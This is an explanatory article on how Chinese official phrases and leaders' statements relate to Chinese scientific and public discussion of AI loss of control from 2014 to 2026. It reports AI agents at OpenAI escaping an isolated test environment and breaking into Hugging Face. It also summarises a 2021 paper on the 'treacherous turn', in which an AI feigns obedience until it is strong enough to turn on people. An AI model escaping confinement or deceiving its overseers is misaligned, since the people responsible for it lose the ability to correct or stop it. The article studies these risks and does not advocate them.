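# Official statements and Chinese public discussion of AI loss of control

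## How official statements set the bounds of public discussion in China

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese scientists, journalists and internet users discussed the possibility years before China's leaders did. Chinese Communist Party leaders adopted some of their language between 2023 and 2026, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, publicly called for measures to prevent loss of control.

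It is hard to judge from outside China how an announcement like that affects public discussion. The Party runs or supervises the Chinese press. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organization RAND, quotes Xi's 2016 instruction that media sponsored by the Party and government "must carry the party surname". So an obvious guess is that people in China talk about dangerous AI once they get an official cue. A cue here means a dated statement in which a Party or state body tells officials, editors and scholars how they may discuss an issue. Testing the guess requires knowing which statements count as cues and how Chinese readers recognize them.

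### Degrees of lost control

*Shikong* (loss of control) is an ordinary word that Chinese speakers also use for a skidding car, and it covers problems of very different severity. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel defined loss of control fairly broadly, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 defines full loss of control more strictly, as a situation in which the system is beyond effective human control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

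*AI会否失控毁灭人类？*, an explainer in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, applies the stricter sense of "loss of control" to the events of July 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It treats one intrusion as still far from loss of control. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, was less reassuring about the break-in, saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system.

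Chinese officials use *shikong* ("loss of control") across the same range. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, they asked developers to get better at detecting improper behavior, intervening, blocking it and recovering. Those remedies work only if someone can still intervene. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, raised a larger worry in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), calling for vigilance over whether self-improving AI might develop at a speed and in a direction beyond human prediction and control. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong* is therefore not necessarily warning of extreme AI risk, meaning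 mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

### Which texts carry authority

*Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects 337,056 laws, regulations and ministry rules that China's central authorities issued from 1949 to early 2023. Laws from the National People's Congress, the legislature, rank highest, followed by regulations from the State Council, China's cabinet, and then the rules of individual ministries. The issuing body addresses each text to officials and expects them to notice it, interpret it and respond.

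The Party's texts rank above the state's. In *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*, Snape places the report to the five-yearly Party Congress at the top, as the document from which all others should flow. A long campaign follows the Congress, in which members study the report, theorists expand on it and policymakers carry it out. Wang gives the same high rank to other texts that leaders approve collectively, including five-year plans and the communiqués of the Central Committee, the Party's body of senior officials. Open argument is supposed to stop once leaders have approved these texts. According to China Daily's *Follow the Guidance of the Third Plenary Session of the 19th CPC* (2021), members may speak their minds before the Central Committee makes a decision, but must then implement it "without fail" and take complaints through internal procedures.

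The authority of Xi's speeches is harder to judge. Party rules now require officials to keep regulations and policy documents in line with his speeches, so in practice an official who ignores one takes a risk. But in a speech, Xi can still go beyond what the leadership as a whole has agreed.

For the state documents in the middle ranks, zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index, supplies dated examples.

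| Text | An example on AI | Who treats it as an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decisions, Party Congress reports | Third Plenum Decision, July 2024 | All Party members, and through them the government |
| Xi's speeches and instructions | Politburo study session, April 2025 | Officials, who align their own documents with them |
| State Council documents | "AI Plus" opinions, August 2025 | Ministries and local governments |
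| Ministry rules | Interim measures on generative AI, July 2023 | Regulators and the firms under them |
| Technical standards and frameworks | Framework 3.0, September 2026 | AI companies |
| Newspaper commentary | *People's Daily* editorials | Editors, scholars and officials in search of approved wording |

An official text's rank is a poor guide to how much it constrains companies. TC260 wrote Framework 3.0 with research institutes and firms, under the guidance of the internet regulator, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports. The framework has no legal force, but in an interview for CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, and advised companies to meet it for that reason. Some standards constrain companies even more. China Media Project, a research group that follows the language of Chinese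 official media, notes that nobody may legally launch a model in China without filing it with the regulator and passing the regulator's standards.

A line in a Central Committee decision, by contrast, may require officials to build something without specifying what. Sun and colleagues sort directives into those that prohibit, authorize, mandate, urge flexible methods or stay ambiguous. They draw on the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang's argument that central leaders deliberately mix clear and unclear orders so that lower officials can improvise. If she is right, a vague clause about AI could start a discussion by leaving ministries and scholars to fill in the details.

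Outsiders tend to read any official document as the view of "China", which can mislead them when the document comes from low in the hierarchy. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that touched on human control of AI. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, treats these norms as soft law from a single ministry, not necessarily the view of the leadership.

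Newspaper articles are also ranked by authority. In the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's paper, editorials rank first and "commentator" articles second, and Wang reports that both carry views the Central Committee has approved. Other authoritative pieces appear under punning pen names such as Zhong Yin, which sounds like a contraction of "important voice". An article that a senior person signs with his own name, especially in a lesser paper, has only partial authority, so officials can take it seriously without treating it as a decision. Most of what Chinese scientists have published about AI risk belongs in this last group, even when the scientist is eminent.

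### How a set phrase works

Officials scan all these texts for set phrases (提法, *tifa*), which others repeat exactly, and read changes in them as signals. In China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012), Qian Gang calls these phrases political signposts and says they are always deliberate. The Party claims that its set phrases are scientifically accurate, so a paraphrase counts as an error. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* repeats a saying among bureaucrats, taken from the historian Michael Schoenhals, that if the wording is off by a millimeter, the theory is off by a thousand kilometers.

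Leaders argue over a new phrase in internal documents and publish it once they have settled on it. Officials then declare their position (表态, *biaotai*) by repeating it word for word. Anyone who dislikes the policy can stay silent, and open dissent usually goes little further than that.

Wang's main example is the balance between economic growth and national security. From 2002 the Party's line was that development must be its top priority. In 2014 Xi tried out several phrases that gave security the same priority as development, and the newspapers largely ignored them. The eventual wording, "integrated approach to development and security" (统筹发展和安全), appeared once in a database of Chinese newspapers for 2014 and 40 times in 2019. A Central Committee plenum adopted it in October 2020, and the count rose to 655 for that year and 1,594 for 2021.

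Editors adopted the phrase when the Central Committee did, six years after Xi. Wang infers that other leaders had been quietly resisting, though he concedes that nobody could have known this in 2014, because their silence became noticeable only once others began repeating the phrase. Part of the gap may have arisen because Xi was still varying his words, which left editors no fixed phrase to copy. The figures count only one exact wording, so they are weak evidence of how much editors were writing about security in other terms.

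Word counts within a single document are even less informative. Foreign analysts emphasized that the word *anquan* appeared 91 times in Xi's 2022 report to the Party Congress, up from 54 in 2017. Wang thinks this is the wrong way to identify a set phrase.

### Safety or security

*Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. On the cover of Framework 3.0, which TC260 published in Chinese and English, it appears once as the "Safety" of the title and once inside the "Cybersecurity" of the committee's name. Consider the clause on AI in the Third Plenum's Decision of July 2024, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. It can go into English as:

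- "Establish an AI *safety* supervision system."
- "Establish an AI *security* supervision system."

The first version makes English readers think of models that malfunction or escape oversight, while the second sounds like protection against hackers, foreign powers or subversive content. Both are faithful to the Chinese, and only the surrounding text can give a reason to prefer one.

Translators differ on whether to render 安全 as "safety" or "security". The zh-ai-community index translates the title of Chinese regulators' standard for chatbots and similar services, 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, as basic "security requirements". CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses "safety" in its translation of a later draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, although it says the draft is mainly about stopping AI from producing content the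 Party objects to, including criticism of its monopoly on power. Conversely, DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) has "security" in its title, but the text traces public worry about AI from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", contributes to a disagreement among foreign analysts. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, sees growing evidence that Chinese scientists and officials share the concern about catastrophic risk. China Media Project warns against reading too much agreement into a shared word. The standards that the internet regulator released in March 2025 require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions, and they list violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. The two positions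 are compatible, since a government can fear both losing control of AI and chatbots giving unwelcome answers about Taiwan. But the word *anquan* alone in an official text is not evidence of the first fear, and *shikong* ("loss of control") is better evidence, which is one reason it matters that leaders have started using it in speeches.

### What a cue can change, and what came first

An official cue can affect discussion in several ways, and they leave different traces.

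**Permission** is whether people may say something at all. Qian Gang told the Lowy Institute that in communist countries, rules govern what one can and cannot say. For AI, permission seems to have come early, at least in technical circles. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper arguing that superhuman AI would end in catastrophe without countermeasures, and he later lectured on the subject. If people were already free to make a claim, a later cue did not give them permission to make it.

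**Prominence** is how often and how conspicuously a claim appears. The jump in newspaper mentions of balancing development and security, from 40 to 1,594, is a change in prominence, since nobody had banned the idea in 2019.

**Standing** is the authority a speaker has when making the claim. A professor who warns of loss of control speaks for himself until the leadership adopts the phrase. He can then present the same research as a contribution to national policy. He may also receive funding, since the government often funds research into a new official concept. Standing matters a good deal in Chinese AI policy because, as Sheehan observes, academics fill the government's advisory bodies and have more influence than company executives. Gao himself has lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, on AI.

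Interpreting any official statement about AI loss of control therefore requires checking whether it came before or after the discussion around it. The statement may have prompted the discussion, officials may have taken up what others were already saying, or both may have been responding to another event.

China's abandonment of "dynamic zero-Covid" in 2022 shows how hard it can be to trace the influence of official statements on public discussion, even when the dates are well documented. Protests grew in late November after a deadly fire in Urumqi. On November 29 health officials did not use the term at a briefing, and the next day Vice Premier Sun Chunlan also left it out, an omission that Asia Society's *Breaking the Chains* describes as a break with precedent. The following morning, the state-backed *Global Times* published an article quoting Chinese experts, according to Daily Maverick.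 On December 7 the State Council issued a notice on the "further optimization" of Covid measures. Five of the 16 commentaries that the *People's Daily* published under the name Zhong Yin that month had "optimization" in the headline, according to China Media Project's *China's Political Discourse December 2022*.

Editors who used the phrase "optimize and adjust epidemic prevention and control measures" were clearly following a cue, since the wording is too specific to have been chosen by chance. China Media Project found official media in Guangzhou using it in late November, before the State Council's notice, so editors there were probably working from an earlier instruction. The argument behind the phrase may have had a different origin, since protesters had made it first and a fast-spreading variant of the virus was putting pressure on everyone.

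Ideas also pass from experts to the leadership. Chinese air force theorists were writing about a "world-class air force" by 2013 or 2014, and in early 2016 Xi announced that the whole military should become "world-class". Wang thinks the phrase very likely came from the theorists. Sheehan gives a similar account of AI, in which elite scientists issued warnings before the Party made clearer statements, though his evidence for the order of events is stronger than his evidence that the warnings led to the statements.

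Outside events may prompt both official statements and press coverage, an explanation that is easy to overlook. On September 15, 2026, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about warnings from American researchers, and that he relied largely on stock phrases such as "safe, reliable and controllable". A Chinese newspaper that covered the danger that week could have been following him or responding to the same American news.

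Timing can settle some of these cases, and statistical tests on article counts can help, but both rely on published material. An editor who prints a warning the day before a leader's speech may be ahead of the leadership, or may have received an internal circular the week before. A lead of several years is much harder to explain by an internal circular.

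## Chinese discussion of superintelligence before official endorsement, 2014–2022

In October 2023 Xi Jinping introduced an initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. By then Chinese internet users had been arguing about machines that surpass humans for nearly nine years, and Chinese scientists for almost as long. These early discussions may have been small, though, and people may have been free to hold them all along.

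### Warnings from abroad, hopes at home

Much of the vocabulary was foreign. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" to mean machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. He worried that such a system might improve itself faster than people could react, and then pursue goals they had never intended. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) analyzed 395 articles about AI ethics on WeChat, China's most popular social media platform, and found that they often cited Bostrom's book. The principles they cited most were Isaac Asimov's older, fictional laws of robotics. Users of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers and students, seldom cited anything. When they worried about a threat to humanity, they tended to bring up *The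 Matrix* or *Black Mirror*.

Stephen Hawking's warnings were also familiar, at least to people who wrote about policy. The white paper on AI security that DigiChina translated acknowledges them without agreeing, treating such concern as something that accompanies every wave of AI, especially when the technology is new.

Some of the earliest Chinese writing on the subject was optimistic. In 2014, a Zhihu user quoted by Mao and Shi-Kupfer wrote that he was not afraid of AI. He thought flesh was too fragile for interstellar travel, so civilization would probably have to move from carbon to silicon to survive.

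Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was hopeful for similar reasons. In January 2015 he published an article in a Chinese books weekly on whether humans could build a "superbrain". According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental obstacle and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He reasoned that machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and redesign themselves, and that their components outperform neurons. He hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and that humanity could merge into its evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

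More than eight years before Xi's initiative, a Chinese newspaper printed the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of a system designs a better successor. Huang later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory.

Philosophers also joined the discussion. Lan Jiang of Nanjing University wrote in 2019, in the party-state outlet Guangming Theory, that connecting brains to computers might bring "a new kind of hope for ethics" rather than a disaster. Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was more cautious, describing the spread of AI and automated decisions as a social experiment with uncertain consequences. Unlike Bostrom, who focused on future superintelligence, he was concerned with systems already in use.

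### AlphaGo

In March 2016 a Go match brought machine intelligence to a mass audience. AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and Google said that 60 million people in China watched online. Caixin Global's *Kasparov-IBM Rivalry Reboots as Google Eyes Global Go Title* (2017) says that traditional and new media covered the match daily.

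In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie, the 19-year-old Chinese player ranked first in the world, in Wuzhen, eastern China. Three Chinese journalists told Quartz that officials had orally forbidden their organizations to broadcast the match live. Officials also told one of them not to mention Google at all, and another not to write about its products. A Shanghai streaming company that had sent staff to Wuzhen called them back. A leaked notice quoted by IBTimes UK also banned live text commentary.

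The order left editors free to report the result. McDonald wrote for the Associated Press that Chinese newspapers and websites did so, but briefly and without naming Google. Quartz connected the ban to the Chinese government's long dispute with Google, which had closed its Chinese search service in 2010 after refusing to cooperate with censors. None of the reported instructions concerned the dangers of AI.

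The public reaction had little to do with them either. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Most of the users whose comments Sixth Tone collected called him a hero, while a few mocked his earlier boasting. Others were angry about the blackout. One Weibo user cited in *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) asked whether the political environment had become so dangerous that the media could not cover something the public cared about.

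A 2017 WeChat article used AlphaGo to introduce a discussion of AI ethics, and Mao and Shi-Kupfer count its author among those who expected a new civilization to replace an inferior old one. They also found that Zhihu users' fears of machines overtaking the human race were particularly common before 2018. They name science fiction as the influence, though AlphaGo may also have contributed. The fear seems to have faded on Zhihu well before ChatGPT revived it.

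### Scientists argue over strong AI

Chinese researchers often use "strong AI" (强人工智能) where English speakers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a system that can handle every kind of intelligent task rather than one narrow type. In 2018 Huang and another computer scientist, Zhou Zhihua, argued about strong AI in consecutive issues of the China Computer Federation's magazine. According to a later summary by Huang and his coauthors, Zhou held that mainstream academics did not treat AGI as a goal and advised against actively working on it. Huang replied that humanity would not stay satisfied with weak AI and that nobody could halt the evolution of intelligence.

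The debate was substantive, with both men giving reasons for their views, and it took place within their profession. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, thought at the time that existing methods were flawed and true AI was very far off, which made the question less pressing.

Other prominent scientists took up the subject a little later. Sheehan dates the first public remarks on AI safety by Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and Turing Award winner, to around 2020. Zeng Yi, who directed the Beijing Academy's research center on AI ethics and safety, was one of the most prolific authors in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's WeChat sample. Both men issued their better-known warnings in 2023.

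By 2022 Zhang himself had begun to speak of lost control, but he meant that engineers could not make neural networks reliable. He told an internet conference in Wuzhen that people had expected to lose control of robots only once the robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." Of the ways people might misuse AI, he took fraud with fake video seriously and dismissed weapons. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, as Logogram points out, which gives him some reason to stress such problems. The speech is an early use of "loss of control" by an eminent Chinese scientist, but he was not warning of extreme AI risk.

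### The 2021 paper on artificial general intelligence

Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo on AI, published a warning of extreme risk in June 2021 with Huang and five others.

Engineers can control the first version of an AGI, but if the system can redesign itself, it will set its own rules of development, and will probably do so more efficiently than its makers. Gao and his coauthors borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human skills as a landscape and the tasks computers can perform as a rising sea. The critical moment comes when the water covers AI design. Machines then do the research that produces better machines, and their abilities far exceed human understanding, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

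Gao and his coauthors doubt that testing would catch a dangerous system before it reaches that point, for a reason they take from Bostrom. A weak system poses little danger because people can control it, so its obedience reveals little about what it will do once it is stronger than they are. Bostrom calls a later switch to disobedience a "treacherous turn". The coauthors compare the problem to an employer's difficulty in fully observing an employee, except that the AI system can adapt its strategy to everything it knows about the people overseeing it. Nobody can yet explain how large neural networks reach their decisions, so looking inside the system is not yet a reliable alternative to testing.

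They conclude that if an intelligence explosion occurs, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic", and that people should therefore look for countermeasures now and aim for a controlled explosion with the right starting conditions.

"Inevitably" is stronger than their argument supports. When they discuss betrayal directly, they call it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence *may* turn on people. This justifies precautions, but it does not show that catastrophe is the default outcome.

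Their countermeasures are of two kinds. During research, they want developers to make models easier to interpret, to write explicit rules limiting what a system may do, and to monitor its behavior so that someone outside can interrupt it. Once AGI is in use, they look to its motives, and here they go through Bostrom's options:

- **Direct specification** gives the system rules or goals, but programmers struggle to state them precisely. A machine that must make people smile could do so by stimulating their facial muscles.
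- **Domesticity** shapes a system's motives so that it keeps its own ambitions within set limits.
- **Augmentation** starts with a well-motivated agent and makes it more intelligent, with the danger that its motives change along the way.
- **Indirect normativity** gives the system a procedure for working out the right standards by itself.

The coauthors find none of the four satisfactory and turn to loading human values into the machine. Logogram finds this part of the paper confused. The coauthors first call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instill values, then say that reproducing human values would require emulating a whole brain. They also want AGI built on "meta-learning", in which systems learn how to learn, yet conclude that AGI should serve people passively rather than learn on its own initiative. The paper is weak as a research plan but useful as evidence because of who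 wrote it and when.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state advisory body, paid for the work behind the paper through a consulting project on developing AI that was secure (*anquan*) and under China's own control. The advisory system had therefore already asked for research on *anquan* in some sense. The project's title suggests more interest in technological self-reliance than in human extinction, so the scientists probably introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion themselves. The science ministry's ethical norms followed a few months later, but the leadership did not publicly take up the paper's warning.

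Gao and his coauthors complained that Chinese academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI than to the safety of AGI, and that China lagged behind foreign research on AGI safety. Sheehan similarly concludes that concern about extreme risk remained on the margins of both technical discussion and policy debate until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### How much of the discussion concerned extreme risk

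Two studies of published articles and posts give a rough idea of how far such concerns spread beyond specialists. The larger, by Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer, covers about 140,000 articles on AI published on WeChat and *People's Daily* Online between 2015 and 2018. The researchers expected WeChat authors to challenge the official view. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, and sorted the resulting topics into broader frames.

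AI coverage on WeChat was surprisingly similar to that in the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Companies and government bodies dominated both, and most articles praised AI's economic potential, with little critical debate. On *People's Daily* Online, the researchers found no prevalent topic concerning social and ethical questions. A topic model detects only recurring themes, so it could have missed an occasional article about AI escaping human control, but regular warnings about superintelligence should have shown up.

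Mao and Shi-Kupfer deliberately looked for critical discussion by searching WeChat and Zhihu for "AI ethics" and "AI morality". The results ran from November 2014 to the end of 2020. They removed duplicates, plain news reports and very short posts, then read the remaining 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts and coded up to three hopes or concerns in each.

| Concern | Share on WeChat | Share on Zhihu |
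|---|---|---|
| Responsibility when AI fails | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Humanity | 10.3% | 9.1% (doubtful) |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
| Employment | 8% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

"Humanity", the category closest to extreme AI risk, includes fears that machines might threaten the human race, but also fears that people will become isolated or that patients will miss the human touch. Extreme risk therefore probably made up less than a tenth of the concerns in WeChat articles about AI ethics. Its share must have been much smaller in all WeChat writing about AI.

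The Zhihu figure may be wrong. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call employment the second most common concern there, yet no concern in the table has a higher share. They also say that Zhihu users put more emphasis on the future of humanity than WeChat authors did. If so, the true Zhihu share was probably higher than 9.1 percent. The table also counts some fears of runaway AI under "autonomy", because Zhihu users imagined a self-aware machine manipulating people. The search terms would have missed anyone who wrote about superintelligence without using the words "ethics" or "morality".

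The difference between the platforms matters more than the exact numbers. Researchers wrote 47.1 percent of the WeChat articles, and media and technology companies wrote much of the rest. On Zhihu, 65.3 percent of authors were members of the general public and 0.8 percent had a government background. Zhihu authors were more likely to concentrate on the risks of AI (38.7 percent, compared with 27.1 percent on WeChat), but more of them were also plainly optimistic. The fear of machines overtaking people seems to have been strongest among people with little connection to officials, who had picked it up from American films, so they were probably not following an official cue.

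Zhihu users also asked little of the government. Their most common recommendation, at 28.3 percent, was that individuals or humankind should improve themselves and adapt. One user advised learning some programming, on Sun Tzu's principle of knowing one's enemy. WeChat authors were far more likely to ask for laws and standards.

### Whether censors ever forbade the subject

There is little evidence that China had a ban on discussing extreme AI risk that leaders could have lifted after 2022. Mao and Shi-Kupfer describe censorship and covert steering of opinion as general features of Chinese social media, but they report no order or deletion aimed at talk of AI escaping human control. The documented order from this period, on an AlphaGo match, concerned live coverage and Google. Sixth Tone mentions a deleted Weibo post about the same match, but the post was a wealthy heir's taunt at Ke Jie,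 and the heir may have deleted it himself.

Leaked censorship directives show what a real ban looks like. In April 2017 China Digital Times, a website that archives such orders, published one about Guo Wengui, an exiled tycoon who was promising to reveal corruption among China's elite. It told websites not to report, forward or comment on anything related to him without an order from above, even articles from official media. Another order that month told websites to control negative commentary on a new economic zone and to add keywords for filtering.

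Chinese scientists could hardly have discussed superintelligence as openly as they did if they had been under an order like the one on Guo. Huang used his own name when he published in a newspaper and argued with a colleague in a professional magazine. A state academy funded the 2021 paper. Logogram's explanation is that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable leeway on subjects where the leadership has not settled on a view. The leadership had no public position on superintelligence before 2023.

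The archives cannot rule out a less visible restriction. In testimony to a US congressional commission, China Digital Times said it had collected more than 2,700 leaked instructions issued between 2004 and 2017. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors press freedom, counted 341 for 2013 and 2014, and by 2017 it saw a sharp decline in leaks even as censorship grew more ambitious. An order about AI issued in 2019 might therefore never have leaked. Leaked instructions are also imperfect records, since officials often give them orally and some apply to only one province or sector. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample has a similar gap, because they collected posts that search engines could still find and would have missed any that censors had already removed.

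People could also criticize AI products already in use, at least when the target was a company. These products were much closer to daily life than superintelligence. In 2018, the Chinese firm Megvii released a demonstration of a system for watching pupils' faces and emotions in school, and Weibo users attacked it. The education ministry responded by issuing guidance on educational apps and said it intended to regulate AI in schools.

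If authors were holding back, it was more likely about how AI was being used in China. WeChat articles about biased algorithms took most of their examples from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software, which favored men. The only Chinese cases they mentioned were commercial platforms that charged some customers more than others. Mao and Shi-Kupfer do not attribute this to caution, and foreign cases may have been better documented. Still, writing about a hypothetical superintelligence was less risky for a Chinese author than writing about the local police's cameras.

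## The phrases "safe, reliable and controllable" and "always under human control"

Before 2023, China's leaders had no public position on superintelligence, but they had a stock phrase about AI risk, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). In October 2023 Xi endorsed a second phrase, that AI must remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Chinese authors writing about extreme risk could quote either phrase for political cover. But neither phrase originally referred to extreme risk, and officials have used "controllable" to mean several things.

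### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo

The State Council used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in July 2017, in a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), the phrase ends a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI: changes in employment, effects on law and social theory, violations of privacy, and strains on international relations. In a later passage on supervision, the State Council tells officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

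More unusually, the council wanted China to study "robot alienation" with other countries. In Marxist writing, alienation usually means that something people have made comes to dominate them, so this may be an early reference to loss of control. The council did not elaborate. It gave the media the mostly promotional task of spreading news of AI's achievements until its "healthy development" became a consensus across society.

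Xi used the phrase on October 31, 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, where Gao Wen gave the lecture. Most of Xi's published remarks concern economic growth and technological leadership. The phrase appears once, near the end of a paragraph about using AI in health care, housing, smart cities and policing. Xi asked officials to analyze and prevent potential risks, safeguard the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable", in DigiChina's translation.

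The South China Morning Post reported that Xi wanted China to "develop, control and use" AI, so its reporter took control to mean China's control of the technology. That fits another of Xi's remarks at the session, that China must hold critical AI technologies firmly in its own hands. Sheehan similarly reads the leadership's use of the phrase as being about national security and sovereign control, not about whether the systems are technically safe, and he is probably right about the 2018 session.

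The phrase took on a more technical meaning in June 2019, when the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, an expert group under the science ministry, published eight principles for AI governance. *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) lists "safe and controllable" as one of the eight and treats it as a property of the AI system. Under this principle, developers should make their systems more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. In the last principle, the committee also asked for continued research into the potential risks of future "more advanced AI".

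Sheehan dates the first hint of concern about frontier AI in policy documents to 2021, but this line is from 2019. The committee did not specify which risks it meant. Still, a researcher who wanted to study superintelligence at the time could have cited it as more direct support than anything Xi had said.

The committee was also casual about the wording. Its announcement lists the three adjectives as "safe, controllable, reliable", while the principles list them as "safe, reliable, controllable". Party officials would count that difference as an error if this were a true set phrase.

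### What "controllable" has meant

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, observed in DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026 that controllability appears throughout Chinese AI policy but varies widely in meaning. Her examples were political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. The 2019 principles add a fourth meaning, control over the system itself.

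| Meaning | What someone is supposed to control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic supply | Chips, software and other core technology | Xi's call in April 2025 for "independent and controllable" hardware and software |
| Political control | What AI systems tell their users | Tests for violations of "core socialist values" |
| Cybersecurity | Access to systems and data | The 2017 plan's call to protect AI products against attack |
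| Control over the system | How the AI itself behaves | The committee's principles of 2019 |

The domestic-supply meaning of "controllable" is the easiest to recognize, because it usually appears in a fixed expression, "independent and controllable" (自主可控). DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 study session explains that "independent" here means free of problematic foreign dependencies or interference. A Chinese model running on Chinese chips could meet this standard even if it were impossible to stop.

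A model can also be under political control and still be unsafe in the way that worried Gao. China Media Project asked approved Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. A regulator might be satisfied with that answer, but could not tell from it whether people could correct the model if it began pursuing a goal they had not given it.

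### From a user's right to a developer's duty

"Always under human control" has a shorter history. The same expert committee used it in September 2021 in its *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading of controllability and trustworthiness. Under the norms, people should have the right to accept or refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time.

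The translation, CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), then makes "Ensure that AI is always under human control" a new sentence, which an English reader could easily take for a separate and rather sweeping principle. In the Chinese text, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, it is the last clause of the same sentence and reads more like a summary of the rights just listed.

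While drafting the norms, the committee considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The technology news site Verdict described the norms as being about user autonomy and privacy. A right to halt a system matters for loss of control, and another article of the norms asks suppliers to be ready to help others intervene in an emergency. But the committee seems to have had in mind customers who want to stop using an algorithm rather than machines that resist being switched off. It set no penalties for ignoring the norms.

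Two years later the clause reappeared, word for word, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on October 18, 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road program of Chinese-backed infrastructure. In the official English version, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), "R&D entities" are to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. In 2021 users had a right to stop the system, whereas the Initiative gives developers a duty to keep it controllable, which is much closer to what safety researchers ask for.

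The Initiative borrows more than one clause from the committee. In the Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), the same sentence goes on to call for technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust. These are the four terms of the 2019 principles, in the same order. The Initiative's first recommendation also takes its stated goal, raising the common well-being of humanity, and its two conditions, social security and respect for human rights and interests, almost verbatim from the first of those principles. So much shared wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence. These phrases, at least, moved up from an expert committee to the leadership.

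Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy, chaired that committee. Sheehan notes that in the same month Xi announced the Initiative, Xue, Andrew Yao and several foreign scientists published a paper warning that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. Some of the same people therefore contributed to both official cues and expert discussion, which makes it difficult to treat the two as separate and assume that one caused the other. The paper does not show that the committee had extinction in mind in 2021.

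### What Xi's endorsement changed

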